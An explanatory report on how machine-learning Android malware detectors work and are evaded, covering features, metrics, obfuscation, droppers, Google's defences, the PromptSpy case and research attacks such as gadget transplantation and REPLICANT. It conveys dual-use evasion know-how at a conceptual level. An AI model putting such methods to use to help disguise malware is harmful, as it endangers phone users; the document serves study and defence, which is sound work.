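# Adversarial evasion of Android malware detectors and the effect of frequent retraining

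## What does a machine-learning malware detector see, and how is it scored?

A machine-learning malware detector for Android is a classifier, a program that labels an app malicious or benign using patterns found in a large set of apps with known labels. Antivirus companies and researchers turned to such detectors because new software appears faster than people can inspect it by hand. VirusTotal, a service that checks uploaded files with many antivirus engines at once, processes about 1.8 million samples a day, according to *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026).

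Malware authors respond by altering their apps until a detector labels them benign, which researchers call an evasion attack. Both malicious and harmless apps also change from year to year, so a detector trained on old apps makes more mistakes on new ones. Its operators therefore retrain it, and each retraining changes the decision rule an attacker must evade. Whether this makes evasion harder or easier depends on what information the detector receives and how its failures are counted.

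### From package file to vector

An Android app comes as an APK, a ZIP archive. *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors* (Molina-Coronado, Mori and colleagues, 2022) describes its two essential parts. The first is the manifest, a file in which the developer declares the app's components, the hardware it needs and the permissions it requests. The second is classes.dex, which contains the compiled code.

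Take an app from FakeInstaller, a malware family whose members hide in repackaged copies of popular apps and send text messages to expensive premium numbers during installation. It was the largest family in the collection behind Drebin, the detector from which much later research descends. Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2017), in *Drebin*, a paper they first presented in February 2014, process such an app by static analysis: they read its files without running it. The manifest yields four sets of features:

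- hardware components
- requested permissions
- the names of the app's components
- the intents it listens for (system messages, such as the one Android sends when the phone has finished booting)

The disassembled code yields four more:

- calls to API functions that Android protects with a permission
- the permissions the app really uses
- API calls that are common in malware, such as those that read the device's identity or send texts
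- network addresses

Each finding becomes a string of text. For the FakeInstaller app, the strings include the SEND_SMS permission, the telephony hardware entry and the function call that sends a message. The order of the strings has no meaning, and they don't show how the pieces of code connect. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (*More Is Never Less*, 2026) found a median of 199 strings per app, and a maximum of 36,265, in 224,965 Google Play apps from 2021 to 2024.

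A classifier takes numbers as input, so the designer next fixes a vocabulary, a list of strings from the training apps, and gives each string one position in a long vector. The position holds 1 if the app contains the string and 0 otherwise. Drebin's vocabulary had about 545,000 entries, so an ordinary app's vector is almost all zeros. Later researchers shortened the list considerably. Kamol and colleagues went from 501,525 features to 2,390 by dropping those that hardly vary between apps, while *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) keeps the 10,000 with the most weight in a linear model. A string outside the vocabulary has no position, so two apps that differ only in such strings produce identical vectors. Herzog and colleagues found that with a 10,000-string vocabulary, the median app keeps only about 28% of its strings.

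Drebin's main alternatives in the evasion literature are APIGraph and RAMDA. APIGraph starts from the Drebin features and groups API calls that do similar work, so that an app which switches to a newer equivalent of an old call can still produce the same feature. In the experiments of McFadden and colleagues it has 11,912 features. RAMDA is far smaller, with 379 hand-picked permissions, intents and sensitive API calls. (The name also belongs to the neural detector for which its designers chose those features.)

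All of these are static. Static analysis covers every path through the code, including paths that rarely run, and it is fast. Drebin took ten seconds per app on the phones of its day. Static analysis fails when the app downloads its malicious code later, or when the author has obfuscated the code (rewritten it to hide its meaning). Dynamic analysis runs the app in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, with simulated user input and logs its behaviour. It can catch code that arrives at runtime. But the log covers only behaviour that the simulation triggered, some malware detects the sandbox and doesn't run its malicious code there, and running hundreds of thousands of apps takes a lot of computing time.

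Kamol and colleagues compared the approaches on the same 858,859 apps. When the training and test apps came from the same period, one tree-based classifier reached an F1 (a combined accuracy score, defined below) of 91.6 out of 100 on static features and 85.2 on sandbox logs. Features from the app's function-call graph gave 91.5, and the best combination gave 92.6, so the sandbox added little here. However, they started with about 1.5 million apps and kept only those for which every extraction succeeded, so the comparison excludes apps that broke the static tools or left an incomplete sandbox report.

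### From vector to verdict

Drebin's classifier is a linear support vector machine. Training gives each string s a weight w(s), chosen so that the boundary between malicious and benign training apps has the widest possible margin. To judge a new app, the detector adds up the weights of the strings present and compares the sum with a threshold t:

score(app) = Σ w(s), over all strings s in the app; malware if score > t

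For FakeInstaller, Arp and colleagues list the five strings that contributed most: two text-sending calls (1.12 and 0.52), the SEND_SMS permission (0.84), the telephony hardware entry (0.57) and the permission to read the phone's state (0.50). The first four are all traces of sending a text, so the sum counts that one activity four times.

A random forest consists of many decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no tests on single features, and the trees vote on the result. Neural networks pass the vector through successive layers of weighted sums with a nonlinear step between them. DeepDrebin, an early example, has two hidden layers of 200 units on Drebin's features. More recent networks mostly change the training goal. HCC uses the names of malware families as extra guidance, and the detector in *DRMD* (2025) learns from rewards. Herzog and colleagues point out that the first layer of such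 a network still adds up one column of weights for each string present, much as a linear model adds up one weight per string. A small linear model is therefore a reasonable guide to neural detectors too, at least at the input, but a poor guide to random forests, because they do not add up feature weights.

A toy detector with six features makes the arithmetic easy to follow. The weights are invented:

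score = 2.0 × (sends SMS) + 1.0 × (reads contacts) + 1.5 × (contacts an unknown server) − 1.0 × (displays a map) − 1.0 × (offers in-app purchase) − 1.0 × (uses cloud backup)

Each bracket is 1 if the app has the feature and 0 if not, and a score above 2.0 means malware.

| App | Features present | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan that sends premium texts and reports to its owner | SMS, unknown server | 3.5 | malware (right) |
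| Trojan that only sends premium texts | SMS | 2.0 | benign (wrong) |
| Honest messaging app | SMS, contacts | 3.0 | malware (wrong) |
| Honest navigation app | contacts, map, in-app purchase | −1.0 | benign (right) |

Like the hypothetical messaging app, most of the benign apps that Drebin wrongly flagged used SMS functions and sensitive data, and had few benign features to offset them.

### Where the labels come from

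Scoring a detector requires knowing which apps are malicious. Nobody knows this for hundreds of thousands of apps, so researchers use VirusTotal to count how many antivirus engines flag each app, then choose a cut-off. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) labels an app benign if no engine flags it and malware if at least four do. It discards the apps in between, about 13% of those in AndroZoo, the public archive used in most of this research. Kamol and colleagues follow the same rule. A deployed detector, however, must also classify the doubtful apps. Engines also change their verdicts over time. The *TESSERACT* dataset ends in 2016 partly because earlier work had found that detections take about a year to settle.

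The cut-off is a convention that varies between studies. Arp and colleagues required two of ten selected scanners to flag an app. For Hypercube, a recent dataset from Google Play, *DRMD* uses a threshold of four, while the work of McFadden and of Herzog uses two. In *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025), Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues ran five detectors on two datasets covering the same years. F1 scores were consistently higher on the dataset with a threshold of 15 engines than on the one with a threshold of four. They suspected that a high threshold selects malware that is easier to detect, although the datasets also differed in their app markets and in how they dated apps. McFadden and colleagues changed only the threshold on Hypercube, and when they raised it from two to four, the share of 2022 malware that detectors missed fell from 63.8% to 46.9%. Miss rates from studies with different thresholds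 are therefore not comparable.

### Counting mistakes

Every verdict falls into one of four groups: malware caught (true positive, TP), malware missed (false negative, FN), benign app flagged (false positive, FP) and benign app passed (true negative, TN). The toy table contains one of each. The standard metrics are ratios of these counts:

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are justified.
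- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of malware caught.
- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of benign apps flagged.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of the two, which is low whenever either of them is low.

Drebin originally achieved a recall of 94% at a false-positive rate of 1%. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, also depends on how common malware is. Among 10,000 apps of which 1,000 are malicious, such a detector raises 940 correct alarms and 90 false ones, a precision of 91%. If half the apps are malicious, the same detector's precision rises to 99%. Pendlebury and colleagues collected estimates of the real share of malware on Android, which ranged from 6% to 18.8%, and settled on 10%. They showed that one version of MaMaDroid, a random forest that uses patterns of API calls, scored an F1 of 0.96 on test data with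 90% malware and 0.30 on data with 10%.

A single F1 also says nothing about how long a detector stays useful. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore introduced area under time (AUT). One trains the detector once, computes a metric f separately for each of N later periods, usually months, and averages neighbouring values:

AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(k) + f(k+1)] / 2, for k = 1 to N − 1

When the detectors were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next 24 months, Drebin had an AUT of F1 of 0.58, MaMaDroid 0.32, and a neural network using Drebin's features 0.64. Drebin's F1 was 0.91 on the same collection when the training and test sets both mixed apps from all three years.

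AUT doesn't show how a detector's performance changes over time. Monthly F1 scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 give an AUT of 0.6, as does a constant 0.6. In the test just described, Drebin beat the neural network for the first few months but scored lower overall, so an operator who retrains every quarter might reasonably prefer Drebin. Chow and colleagues add that the score comes from one particular split of the data, which may happen to be favourable. McFadden and colleagues address this by training on two different years and averaging the results.

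Robustness to evasion has its own metric, the attack success rate (ASR): of the malware that the detector caught before modification, the share that it misses afterwards. The restriction to malware already caught is sensible, because an attacker gains nothing by disguising an app that passes anyway. But it makes ASR misleading on its own. Suppose a detector has a recall of 60% and an ASR of 20%. If attackers modify all their malware, and the apps it missed before stay missed, the share still caught is

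recall × (1 − ASR) = 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48

or 48%. A second detector with a recall of 90% and an ASR of 40% looks twice as fragile, yet it still catches 54%. A detector that flags every app in existence has an ASR of zero. An ASR therefore needs a recall and a false-positive rate beside it.

AUT of ASR, where lower is better, averages the attack success rate across periods. Each period's rate counts only the malware that the detector caught before the attack, so the average can also hide a drop in recall. If recall falls from 80% to 40% while ASR stays at 20%, the average does not change, but the share of malware caught under attack halves from 64% to 32%.

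ASR also depends on the attacker and on how much effort the experimenter allows. McFadden and colleagues allow twenty queries to the detector per app, while Herzog and colleagues allow up to a hundred inserted pieces of benign code. McFadden and colleagues also test only on malware that every detector in the comparison catches. This makes the detectors comparable with one another, but it means one cannot simply multiply their ASR by a detector's overall recall. Raising the label threshold from two engines to four increased the success rate of their attack from 78.8% to 94.1%, partly because attackers practise on stand-in models, which improve with clearer labels.

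### Attacks before and after training

Concept drift is a change over time in apps, or in how their features relate to their labels, that makes old training data less representative. Retraining means fitting the detector again, or updating it, with newer labelled apps. Active learning limits the labelling work by selecting a small number of apps for experts to label, 400 a month in McFadden and colleagues' experiments.

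Evasion takes place after training. In the toy detector, the weights stay fixed and the attacker changes which of the six features the app contains. In poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training apps or their labels so that the detector learns the wrong weights. The two are easy to distinguish when the detector never changes, but this can be harder when its operators retrain it every month, because an app modified in March to evade the detector may end up in April's training set. Herzog and colleagues run one experiment in which the modified apps never enter retraining and another in which they replace the originals in the pool from which new training apps are drawn. The second case is still not poisoning if an expert labels the modified app as malware. It becomes poisoning when the attacker deliberately gets the app mislabeled in the training data, or plants apps to shift the weights.

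## How do Android malware authors evade detection in practice?

Most malware authors can hide the malicious code until the analysis is over, without needing to know how a detector weighs its features. This works against classifiers, human analysts and signature scanners (programs that look for fixed patterns from known malicious files).

### Hiding the malicious code

Obfuscation is the mildest method. An author can rename parts of the program, encrypt text such as server addresses, or have the app work out the name of a function only when it runs. In a detector like Drebin, the strings for that address and that function disappear from the feature vector, although the app behaves as before. The requested permissions stay visible because Android has to read them in the manifest. Molina-Coronado and colleagues describe an earlier test of ten Android antivirus products, every one of which became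 less effective against at least one type of obfuscation. Obfuscation does little against dynamic analysis because, as Yu, Octeau and Ren (2018) explain in *Combating Potentially Harmful Applications with Machine Learning at Google*, an app has to execute its behaviour however obscure its code is.

Packing goes further by compressing and encrypting the app's code and data together, which the app then restores when it starts. Static analysis therefore reveals little more than the manifest and the unpacking routine, but a sandbox can still record what the unpacked code does. In a Windows experiment that Molina-Coronado and colleagues discuss, static detectors tended to flag programs that showed signs of packing, which caused many false alarms. At the time of their paper, it was still unknown whether Android detectors had the same fault.

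A malware author can also leave the malicious code out of the APK and have the app download it after installation. Static analysis may find the download function, but many legitimate apps have one too. Dynamic analysis can catch the malicious code only if it arrives while the app is running in the sandbox, and the malware author controls the server that sends it. Cloaking (behaving harmlessly in a sandbox) defeats dynamic analysis, but the app needs code to check for a sandbox, and Yu and colleagues note that static analysis can help find that code.

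A dropper is an app designed to install a second, malicious app on the phone. Some droppers carry the second app inside their own files, where a static tool can find it if it opens nested packages, but not if it reads only the outer manifest and code. Other droppers fetch the second app from a server, so they contain even less for static analysis to examine. Droppers are also difficult to analyze in a sandbox, because the second app runs only if the sandbox accepts the installation prompt and grants the permissions, as a victim would.

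In the last method, the author publishes a harmless app, waits for people to install it, and adds the malicious behaviour in an update. The first version contains nothing malicious for static or dynamic analysis to find, so "benign" is the correct label for it. Detecting the malware requires analysing the new version. A label in a training set therefore applies to only one version of an app and may be wrong for the next.

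### Google's layers of defence

Google checks apps before publication, at installation and while they run. Its documentation on cloud-based protections, last updated in 2020, describes an automated risk analyser that performs static and dynamic analysis on apps and updates submitted to Google Play, the official store, and refers suspicious ones to a human analyst. A separate risk engine examines the developer, including the account's history, billing details and devices. Yu and colleagues add user ratings, uninstall counts and the certificates with which developers sign their apps. Drebin-style detectors lack this information about developers and users, which malware authors can't change by rewriting an app's code.

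Google reports in *Keeping Google Play & Android app ecosystems safe in 2025* that it runs more than 10,000 safety checks on each app it publishes and continues to check apps after publication. It also added generative AI models that help its reviewers find complex malicious patterns.

Play Protect, Android's built-in malware scanner, covers apps from any source. According to Google's *On-device protections*, it scans each phone daily and contacts Google's servers only when it detects a possible threat. It can also block well-known malware while the phone is offline. When someone installs an app from outside the store, Play Protect compares it with known malicious samples and applies machine learning on the phone. If it finds nothing malicious in an unfamiliar app, it may recommend a code-level scan. If the user agrees, the phone uploads data from the app, and Google analyses it and returns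 a verdict shortly afterwards. Google describes this as a measure against new malware whose authors may have altered it to avoid detection.

Two other layers depend less on the app's code. Google's enhanced fraud protection blocks an installation when the app comes from a browser or messaging app and requests a sensitive permission that fraudsters often abuse. Obfuscating the rest of the app does not evade this rule. Live threat detection watches how apps behave after installation, when downloaded code and malicious updates take effect. SecurityWeek reports that Play Protect can send a suspicious app to Google for review, then warn the user or disable the app if the review confirms the behaviour. Google's *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026) extends the warnings to apps that forward text messages or lay imperceptible content over the screen. Android 17 phones will also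 watch for apps that hide their icon and then launch from the background.

Google's annual figures give some idea of the scale. VietNamNet's *Google chặn 1,75 triệu ứng dụng vi phạm trên Play Store*, a news report on the figures for 2025, sets them beside those of the two previous years:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apps refused by Google Play | 2.28 million | 2.36 million | 1.75 million |
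| Developer accounts banned | 333,000 | 158,000 | 80,000 |
| New malicious apps found outside Google Play | 5 million | 13 million | 27 million |

Play Protect also scanned more than 350 billion apps a day in 2025, counting each installed copy separately, and the fraud rule blocked 266 million installation attempts involving 872,000 different apps.

VietNamNet concludes that criminals are moving from the store to sideloading, the installation of apps from elsewhere. Google likewise credits its defences with discouraging them from using the store. Both may be right, but the counts are not enough to show it. Google refuses apps for breaking any store policy, so many of the refused apps were not malware. Google also expanded the checks that let developers correct common mistakes before submission, which would reduce refusals even if criminals tried just as hard. Outside the store, the number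 of "new" malicious apps can rise because Play Protect scans more apps, or because malware authors produce more altered copies of the same program.

None of these figures shows how much malware gets through. *Keeping 2 billion Android devices safe with machine learning* (Tetali, 2018) reports that machine learning detected 60.3% of the malware that Play Protect identified in 2017. This older figure has the same limitation because it is a share of only the malware Google caught by any method, so it is not the recall of Google's models.

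Google has disclosed even less about how often it updates those models. Tetali describes a loop in which experts confirm a newly found harmful app and Google feeds information about it back into its algorithms. Yu and colleagues write that the models need "constant updating" and receive data from recent apps. In May, Google (2025) introduced rules that search apps on the phone for text or binary patterns typical of malware families, and promised to update them frequently. In its 2026 post, Google adds that it can send new behaviour rules to phones dynamically. However, Google can add a rule for one malware family without retraining a model on millions of apps, so frequent rule updates don't imply frequent retraining. None of these statements gives a retraining interval that could be compared with the monthly schedules common in research.

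### Recent cases

In February 2026 the security company ESET (2026) announced PromptSpy, the first Android malware it knew of that calls a generative AI model while running. PromptSpy gives its operators remote control of the phone. It uses Google's Gemini model only to keep itself from being closed, by pinning itself in the list of recent apps. Many phones allow pinning, but the gesture differs between manufacturers, so a fixed script often fails. PromptSpy instead sends Gemini a description of everything on the screen, follows its instructions on where to tap, and reports the result, repeating this until Gemini confirms that the app is pinned.

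ESET observed all of this in the samples and their network traffic. It also found a dropper that carried PromptSpy among its files and presented it to the user as an update. A related phishing app, signed with the same developer certificate, requested a download link for another app from a server. The server was already offline, so ESET only suspects that the phishing app was the first step towards installing PromptSpy.

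ESET infers that PromptSpy targeted people in Argentina, based on its Spanish-language bait and the website that distributed the dropper. It also infers, with medium confidence, that the developers worked in a Chinese-speaking environment, based on debugging text in simplified Chinese. ESET had not seen PromptSpy on any of its customers' devices and said it might be only a proof of concept. PromptSpy was never on Google Play, and Play Protect blocks the known versions.

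PromptSpy uses Gemini to cope with different screen layouts, not to evade malware detectors. Its developers fixed the prompt in the code, so the malware cannot use it to request a rewrite of itself, and a pattern rule can match such a long fixed text. ESET also mentions Android.Phantom, a recent case in which researchers at the antivirus company Dr.Web found machine-learning models that recognise advertisements in screenshots and click on them. The malware uses these models for advertising fraud rather than evasion.

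Other cases are much simpler. DShield's *Infostealer Targeting Android Devices* describes a Python script that steals data from phones and that none of 64 engines on VirusTotal flagged. The script has no manifest and no compiled Android code, so a detector like Drebin would have nothing to extract. It runs on Android only inside Termux, an app that provides a Linux environment, and the need for Termux and Python limits the number of possible victims. In October 2026, McAfee's *Uncovering a Large-Scale Fake Apps Adware Campaign on Google Play* reported more than 1,900 different adware apps, which exist to show unwanted advertising. Store review clearly misses some apps, but the large number is not evidence that the developers worked out how a classifier makes its decisions.

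### Do criminals attack the classifier itself?

Much academic work on evasion uses gradients, which show how a small change in each input would move a model's score, to calculate which changes to make. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson et al., 2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures and harms involving AI, and found no incident that involved gradient calculations.

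Apruzzese and colleagues then obtained data from a company that uses a deep-learning detector to find phishing websites. In July 2022 the detector was unsure about some 9,000 samples, which human experts had to sort. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The group examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks that attackers have used for decades. These samples were web pages rather than Android apps, but the same reasoning applies to both, since an attacker whose simple method works has no reason to develop a sophisticated one. A practitioner quoted in the paper adds that building a tool that produces varied attacks with no telltale feature in common is harder than doing the calculation.

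They also doubt that researchers properly measure the time and effort an attack takes. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries (attempts submitted to the detector) but was the slowest of the leading teams to finish. The third-placed team used 608 queries and was the fastest. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than an algorithm. An attacker who is paid by results might well prefer the faster team's approach.

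Real systems also give attackers less feedback than a contest does. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, and the outer ones block attacks that depend on large numbers of attempts. Facebook does not respond immediately, so a spammer may not learn which action led to detection.

Later work has mostly supported this view but has not added much evidence from criminals. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real attacks, most of them from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Academics carried out some of these attacks without malice, and others would not have achieved anything useful for a real attacker. In network intrusion detection, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the absence of concrete evidence.

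That absence probably proves less than the title of the 2023 paper suggests. The 9,000 pages in the phishing sample were ones the detector was uncertain about, so a page that fooled it into a confident "benign" would not have been included. A finished file also doesn't show whether its author chose the changes by calculation, experience or luck. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients, but write that "we cannot prove it (yet)".

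Another reply is that attackers don't need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) tests an attack on a non-Android detector. The attack uses gradients to find promising places to change a file, tries several candidates and keeps the best. An attacker without access to the model could do the same with randomly chosen candidates, though this would probably take more attempts because gradients help find the places that matter. The paper assumes that such an attacker exists and gives no example of a criminal doing this.

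An Android malware author can alter an app, submit it to a scanner, and keep whichever version triggers the fewest alarms. This is a query attack, and it requires no knowledge of machine learning. What the author learns and risks with each query depends on the scanner. VirusTotal's many verdicts are more informative than a single yes or no, but they don't directly show how Google's private models would classify the app. A code-level scan by Play Protect tests Google's system, but it also gives Google data from the unfinished malware. An author whose submission to Google Play fails can lose their developer account. Unlimited, low-risk queries to Google's system are therefore hard to get, so experiments that allow only a few queries (twenty in the work of McFadden and colleagues) are closer to this situation than those that give the attacker the whole model.

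Criminals plausibly attack the classifier through trial and error, but there is no proof that they use a model to calculate which changes will evade it. Direct evidence of trial and error is also thin. ESET recorded three samples of PromptSpy's simpler predecessor uploaded to VirusTotal from Hong Kong on 13 January 2026, and four samples of the PromptSpy dropper uploaded from Argentina on 10 February. A developer testing new versions could have uploaded them, but so could a victim or an analyst who found the files suspicious. Convincing evidence would need to include a series of closely related variants from one source, each flagged by fewer engines than the one before.

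## How can a malicious app be changed so that a classifier calls it benign?

Trial and error can succeed because many detectors add up evidence, and an attacker can keep adding to the benign side. Take a trojan that sends premium texts, reads the victim's contacts and reports to an unknown server. The toy detector with six features gives it a score of 2.0 + 1.0 + 1.5 = 4.5, far above the malware threshold of 2.0. The trojan's author then builds in a map, an in-app purchase and a cloud backup, each of which has a weight of −1.0:

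4.5 − 1.0 − 1.0 − 1.0 = 1.5

The detector now labels the trojan benign, although it still sends the texts, reads the contacts and reports to the server. With only two of the additions, its score would have been 2.5, which still counts as malware. The trojan's author only added features, so this is an additive attack.

Herzog and colleagues trace this trick to Lowd and Meek, who showed more than twenty years ago, before Android existed, that spammers could get past email filters by padding a message with words typical of legitimate mail. Later researchers inserted content into malicious PDF files in the same way, which lowered one detector's scores from nearly 100% to a median of about 33%. In each case the malicious evidence remains, but the benign evidence outweighs it. Neural detectors such as DeepDrebin have the same weakness because their first layer also adds up weights.

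### From a changed vector to a changed app

The toy example takes a shortcut, because it only changes three zeros to ones in the detector's input. This is a feature-space attack. In general, the attacker starts from an app's vector x and looks for the change δ that gives the lowest malware score:

minimise score(x + δ), where δ may alter only the permitted features

An attacker who knows the model can easily make a malicious app look benign to it. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) ran such an attack on 100 malicious apps that Drebin had caught. The attack could add and remove features, and it evaded Drebin every time, changing only one feature per app on average.

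However, the attacker needs an app that runs, not just a modified vector. In image recognition, converting the vector back into a picture is easy because its numbers are pixel values. Feature extraction from an Android app discards most of the program, so many different apps share the same vector, and some vectors correspond to no working app. To change the position for an API call from 0 to 1, the attacker has to insert code that contains the call, along with its parameters and any other code it depends on. Changing a 1 to a 0 may mean removing a function that the malware needs.

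Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, analyse this difficulty, the inverse mapping problem. They call the set of real objects, here working apps, the problem space. An attack in the problem space modifies the app itself, and the detector then extracts a vector from the result:

features of the modified app = x + δ + η

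The extra term η stands for side-effect features, which the attacker did not want but had to accept to keep the app working. Suppose a simpler trojan sends texts and contacts an unknown server, for a toy score of 3.5. Adding a map and a cloud backup should lower the score to 1.5. But if the backup code also reads the phone's contacts, it adds a feature with a weight of +1.0, so the score is 2.5 and the detector still flags the trojan.

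Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under the corresponding rules. The reverse holds if the attacker can also turn every permitted change to the feature vector into a working app, which is rarely possible with software. So if an exhaustive search of the feature space finds no way to evade a detector, no working app can evade it either, provided the search covered every change a real attacker could make. A successful feature-space attack doesn't by itself show that a working app can evade the detector, and Herzog and colleagues treat it as only a theoretical upper bound on what attackers can achieve.

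### Four constraints on a real attack

Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints that a problem-space attack has to satisfy:

- **Available transformations** are the changes an attacker can make automatically. Herzog and colleagues allow only additions, so every feature of the original app must still be present afterwards.
- **Preserved semantics** means that the modified app still does its malicious work. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so researchers choose a set of tests and require both versions to pass them.
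- **Plausibility** means that the app still looks genuine to a person who inspects it.
- **Robustness to preprocessing** means that the changes survive any automatic clean-up before classification, such as the removal of code that can never run.

These constraints rule out some simple attacks. One early method only added entries to the manifest. This doesn't break the malware, but a tool that checks for permissions the code never uses could detect and discard the additions.

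The constraints can also conflict. Adding code that never runs is the safest way to preserve an app's behaviour, but clean-up tools try to delete such code. Plausibility is the hardest constraint to measure because it depends on human judgement. Pierazzi and colleagues partly replaced that judgement with simple limits. In their early experiments, insertions tended to add too many permissions, so they allowed each insertion to add at most one new permission, and none that Android classifies as dangerous.

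### Transplanting benign code

Pierazzi and colleagues satisfy the constraints by taking code from real benign apps. They extract code that contains a desired feature, along with the other code it needs, and insert this "gadget" into the malware. They place it behind a condition that is always false when the app runs, but that static analysis cannot easily resolve. The detector therefore extracts the gadget's features, even though the phone never executes the gadget.

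Code taken from a published app looks more natural than an isolated function call whose result the app never uses. Pierazzi and colleagues left out elements that would register the malware as, for example, a PDF reader, because users might notice the new option on their phones.

Transplantation targets only static analysis. The added code never runs, so a sandbox should record much the same behaviour as before. The attack also does not hide the original malicious code, unlike the obfuscation and packing that criminals commonly use. Pierazzi and colleagues avoided obfuscation because some antivirus companies treat it as suspicious in itself, but noted that an attacker could combine it with transplantation.

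An attacker with a collection of gadgets still has to decide which ones to insert. McFadden and colleagues distinguish an attack's capability set, the finite list of modifications that leave the malware working, from its strategy, which selects from that list. A new attack can beat an old one simply because it has better gadgets, so researchers need to compare strategies using the same capability set.

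### Choosing what to add

Evasion is easiest in a white-box attack, where the attacker knows the detector's features, model and weights. Pierazzi and colleagues use a greedy algorithm, which later researchers call APG. It estimates how much each gadget would lower the app's malware score, then selects gadgets, starting with the best, until the predicted score falls below the threshold. For a linear detector such as Drebin, the estimate for a gadget is the sum of the weights of the features it adds, including side effects that the researchers measured in advance by inserting each gadget into a minimal app.

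The evaluation of APG used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018 and two detectors, Drebin's linear support vector machine (SVM) and Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads the weight over more features. APG modified only the malware that each detector had caught, which was 5,330 apps for Drebin and 4,108 for Sec-SVM. Every app whose transplantation finished without an error evaded the detector, and inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds.

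The 100% success rate excludes apps on which the transplantation tool failed. Counting those apps as failed attacks lowers the rate to 89.5% when the attack only had to get just past Drebin, and to 73.3% when it had to get past Sec-SVM by a wide margin. Pierazzi and colleagues attribute the failures to bugs in a research prototype, which could be fixed, but the failures still affect anyone who tries the attack with that tool.

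Few attackers have a detector's weights, but some detectors return a confidence score with each verdict. According to McFadden and colleagues, EvadeDroid adds gadgets at random and keeps each one only if the score falls. AdvDroidZero arranges its possible changes in a tree and uses the change in score after each attempt to decide which branches to try next. Both start afresh with each app and depend heavily on the score, as the toy trojan shows. Its score falls from 4.5 to 3.5 after one addition and to 2.5 after two. An attacker who sees the scores knows that both additions helped, but one who sees only verdicts gets "malware" each time and can't tell which addition was useful.

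REPLICANT, McFadden and colleagues' attack, needs only the detector's verdicts. The attacker first trains a surrogate, a model that stands in for the detector, on other apps. The attacker then trains REPLICANT against the surrogate by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards or penalties. A successful evasion earns a large reward, while each added gadget and each rejected submission brings a small penalty. This training produces a policy, a rule that takes the app's current features and either picks another gadget to add or submits the app to the detector.

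The attacker can reuse this policy on malware it has not seen before and against a different detector. The attack ends when the target detector labels the app benign. After each "malware" verdict, the policy must add at least one more gadget before it can submit the app again. REPLICANT does not retrain on these verdicts, so nearly all it has learned about evasion comes from the surrogate.

### Results on seven detectors

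McFadden and colleagues tested the attacks on the Hypercube dataset. They used seven detectors: Drebin's linear SVM, the hardened SVM, a random forest, DeepDrebin, RAMDA, HCC and DRMD. Each could work with any of three feature spaces: Drebin, APIGraph and RAMDA. They split the training apps of 2021 and 2022 into halves, using one half of each year for surrogates and the other for targets. Seven surrogate detectors and seven targets, each with three feature spaces and two training years, give

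7 × 7 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 1,764

surrogate-target pairs. They repeated the whole experiment with ten random seeds. Every attack could submit each app to the target at most twenty times and received only verdicts in return. Any scores that an attack needed came from the surrogate.

In 42 of the pairs, the surrogate and target differed only in the apps used to train them. The table gives the mean attack success rate, with the mean number of queries per app in brackets.

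| Attack | How it chose additions | Matched surrogate | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | learned policy | 96.6% (3.6) | 78.8% (7.4) |
| APG | largest effect on the surrogate's score | 77.7% (6.5) | 65.2% (9.3) |
| AdvDroidZero | tree search using the surrogate's score | 61.5% (10.6) | 61.5% (10.6) |
| Random choice | at random | 62.6% (10.0) | 59.4% (10.4) |
| EvadeDroid | random trials, kept if the surrogate's score fell | 69.7% (9.9) | 56.6% (11.7) |

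APG's average combines very different results on different detectors. With a matched surrogate, it equalled REPLICANT's 99.1% on the linear SVM, whose score can be predicted exactly by adding up weights. On the random forest, it reached 65.8%, against REPLICANT's 93.3%. On DRMD, which was itself trained with reinforcement learning, it reached only 25.2%, against REPLICANT's 90.2%. Knowing which single gadget most lowers a surrogate's score evidently helps less when the features interact in more complicated ways.

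The comparison puts EvadeDroid and AdvDroidZero at a disadvantage, because both attacks normally use the target's own confidence scores and here had to use a surrogate's. This is a reasonable test of an attacker who sees only verdicts, but it doesn't show how the attacks would rank against a detector that reveals its score. McFadden and colleagues also adapted five reinforcement-learning attacks from Windows malware. The best of them, MEME, reached 73.2% across all pairs, so REPLICANT's design had an advantage of 5.6 percentage points over another learned policy.

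### Why the policy transferred better than finished apps

An older way to use a surrogate is to modify the malware until it evades the surrogate, then send the modified app to the target. McFadden and colleagues tried this with the same policies, gadgets and surrogates. Across all pairs, the modified apps evaded the target in 43.3% of cases, compared with 78.8% when they used the policy directly on the target.

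| Difference between surrogate and target | Policy | Finished apps |
|---|---|---|
| Training apps only (matched) | 96.6% | 59.4% |
| Training year | 96.6% | 59.4% |
| Type of detector | 87.4% | 44.7% |
| Feature space | 78.8% | 42.5% |
| Type of detector, feature space and training year | 73.0% | 41.3% |

Finished apps fail against the target because the attack stops as soon as they evade the surrogate, often with little margin. If the toy detector is the surrogate and the target deducts only 0.3 for a map instead of 1.0, the modified trojan scores 1.5 on the surrogate but 2.2 on the target, which still flags it. A policy in the same position can add another benign feature and submit the app again. It needs only a rough idea of which additions make malware look benign, because it doesn't have to predict the target's exact threshold.

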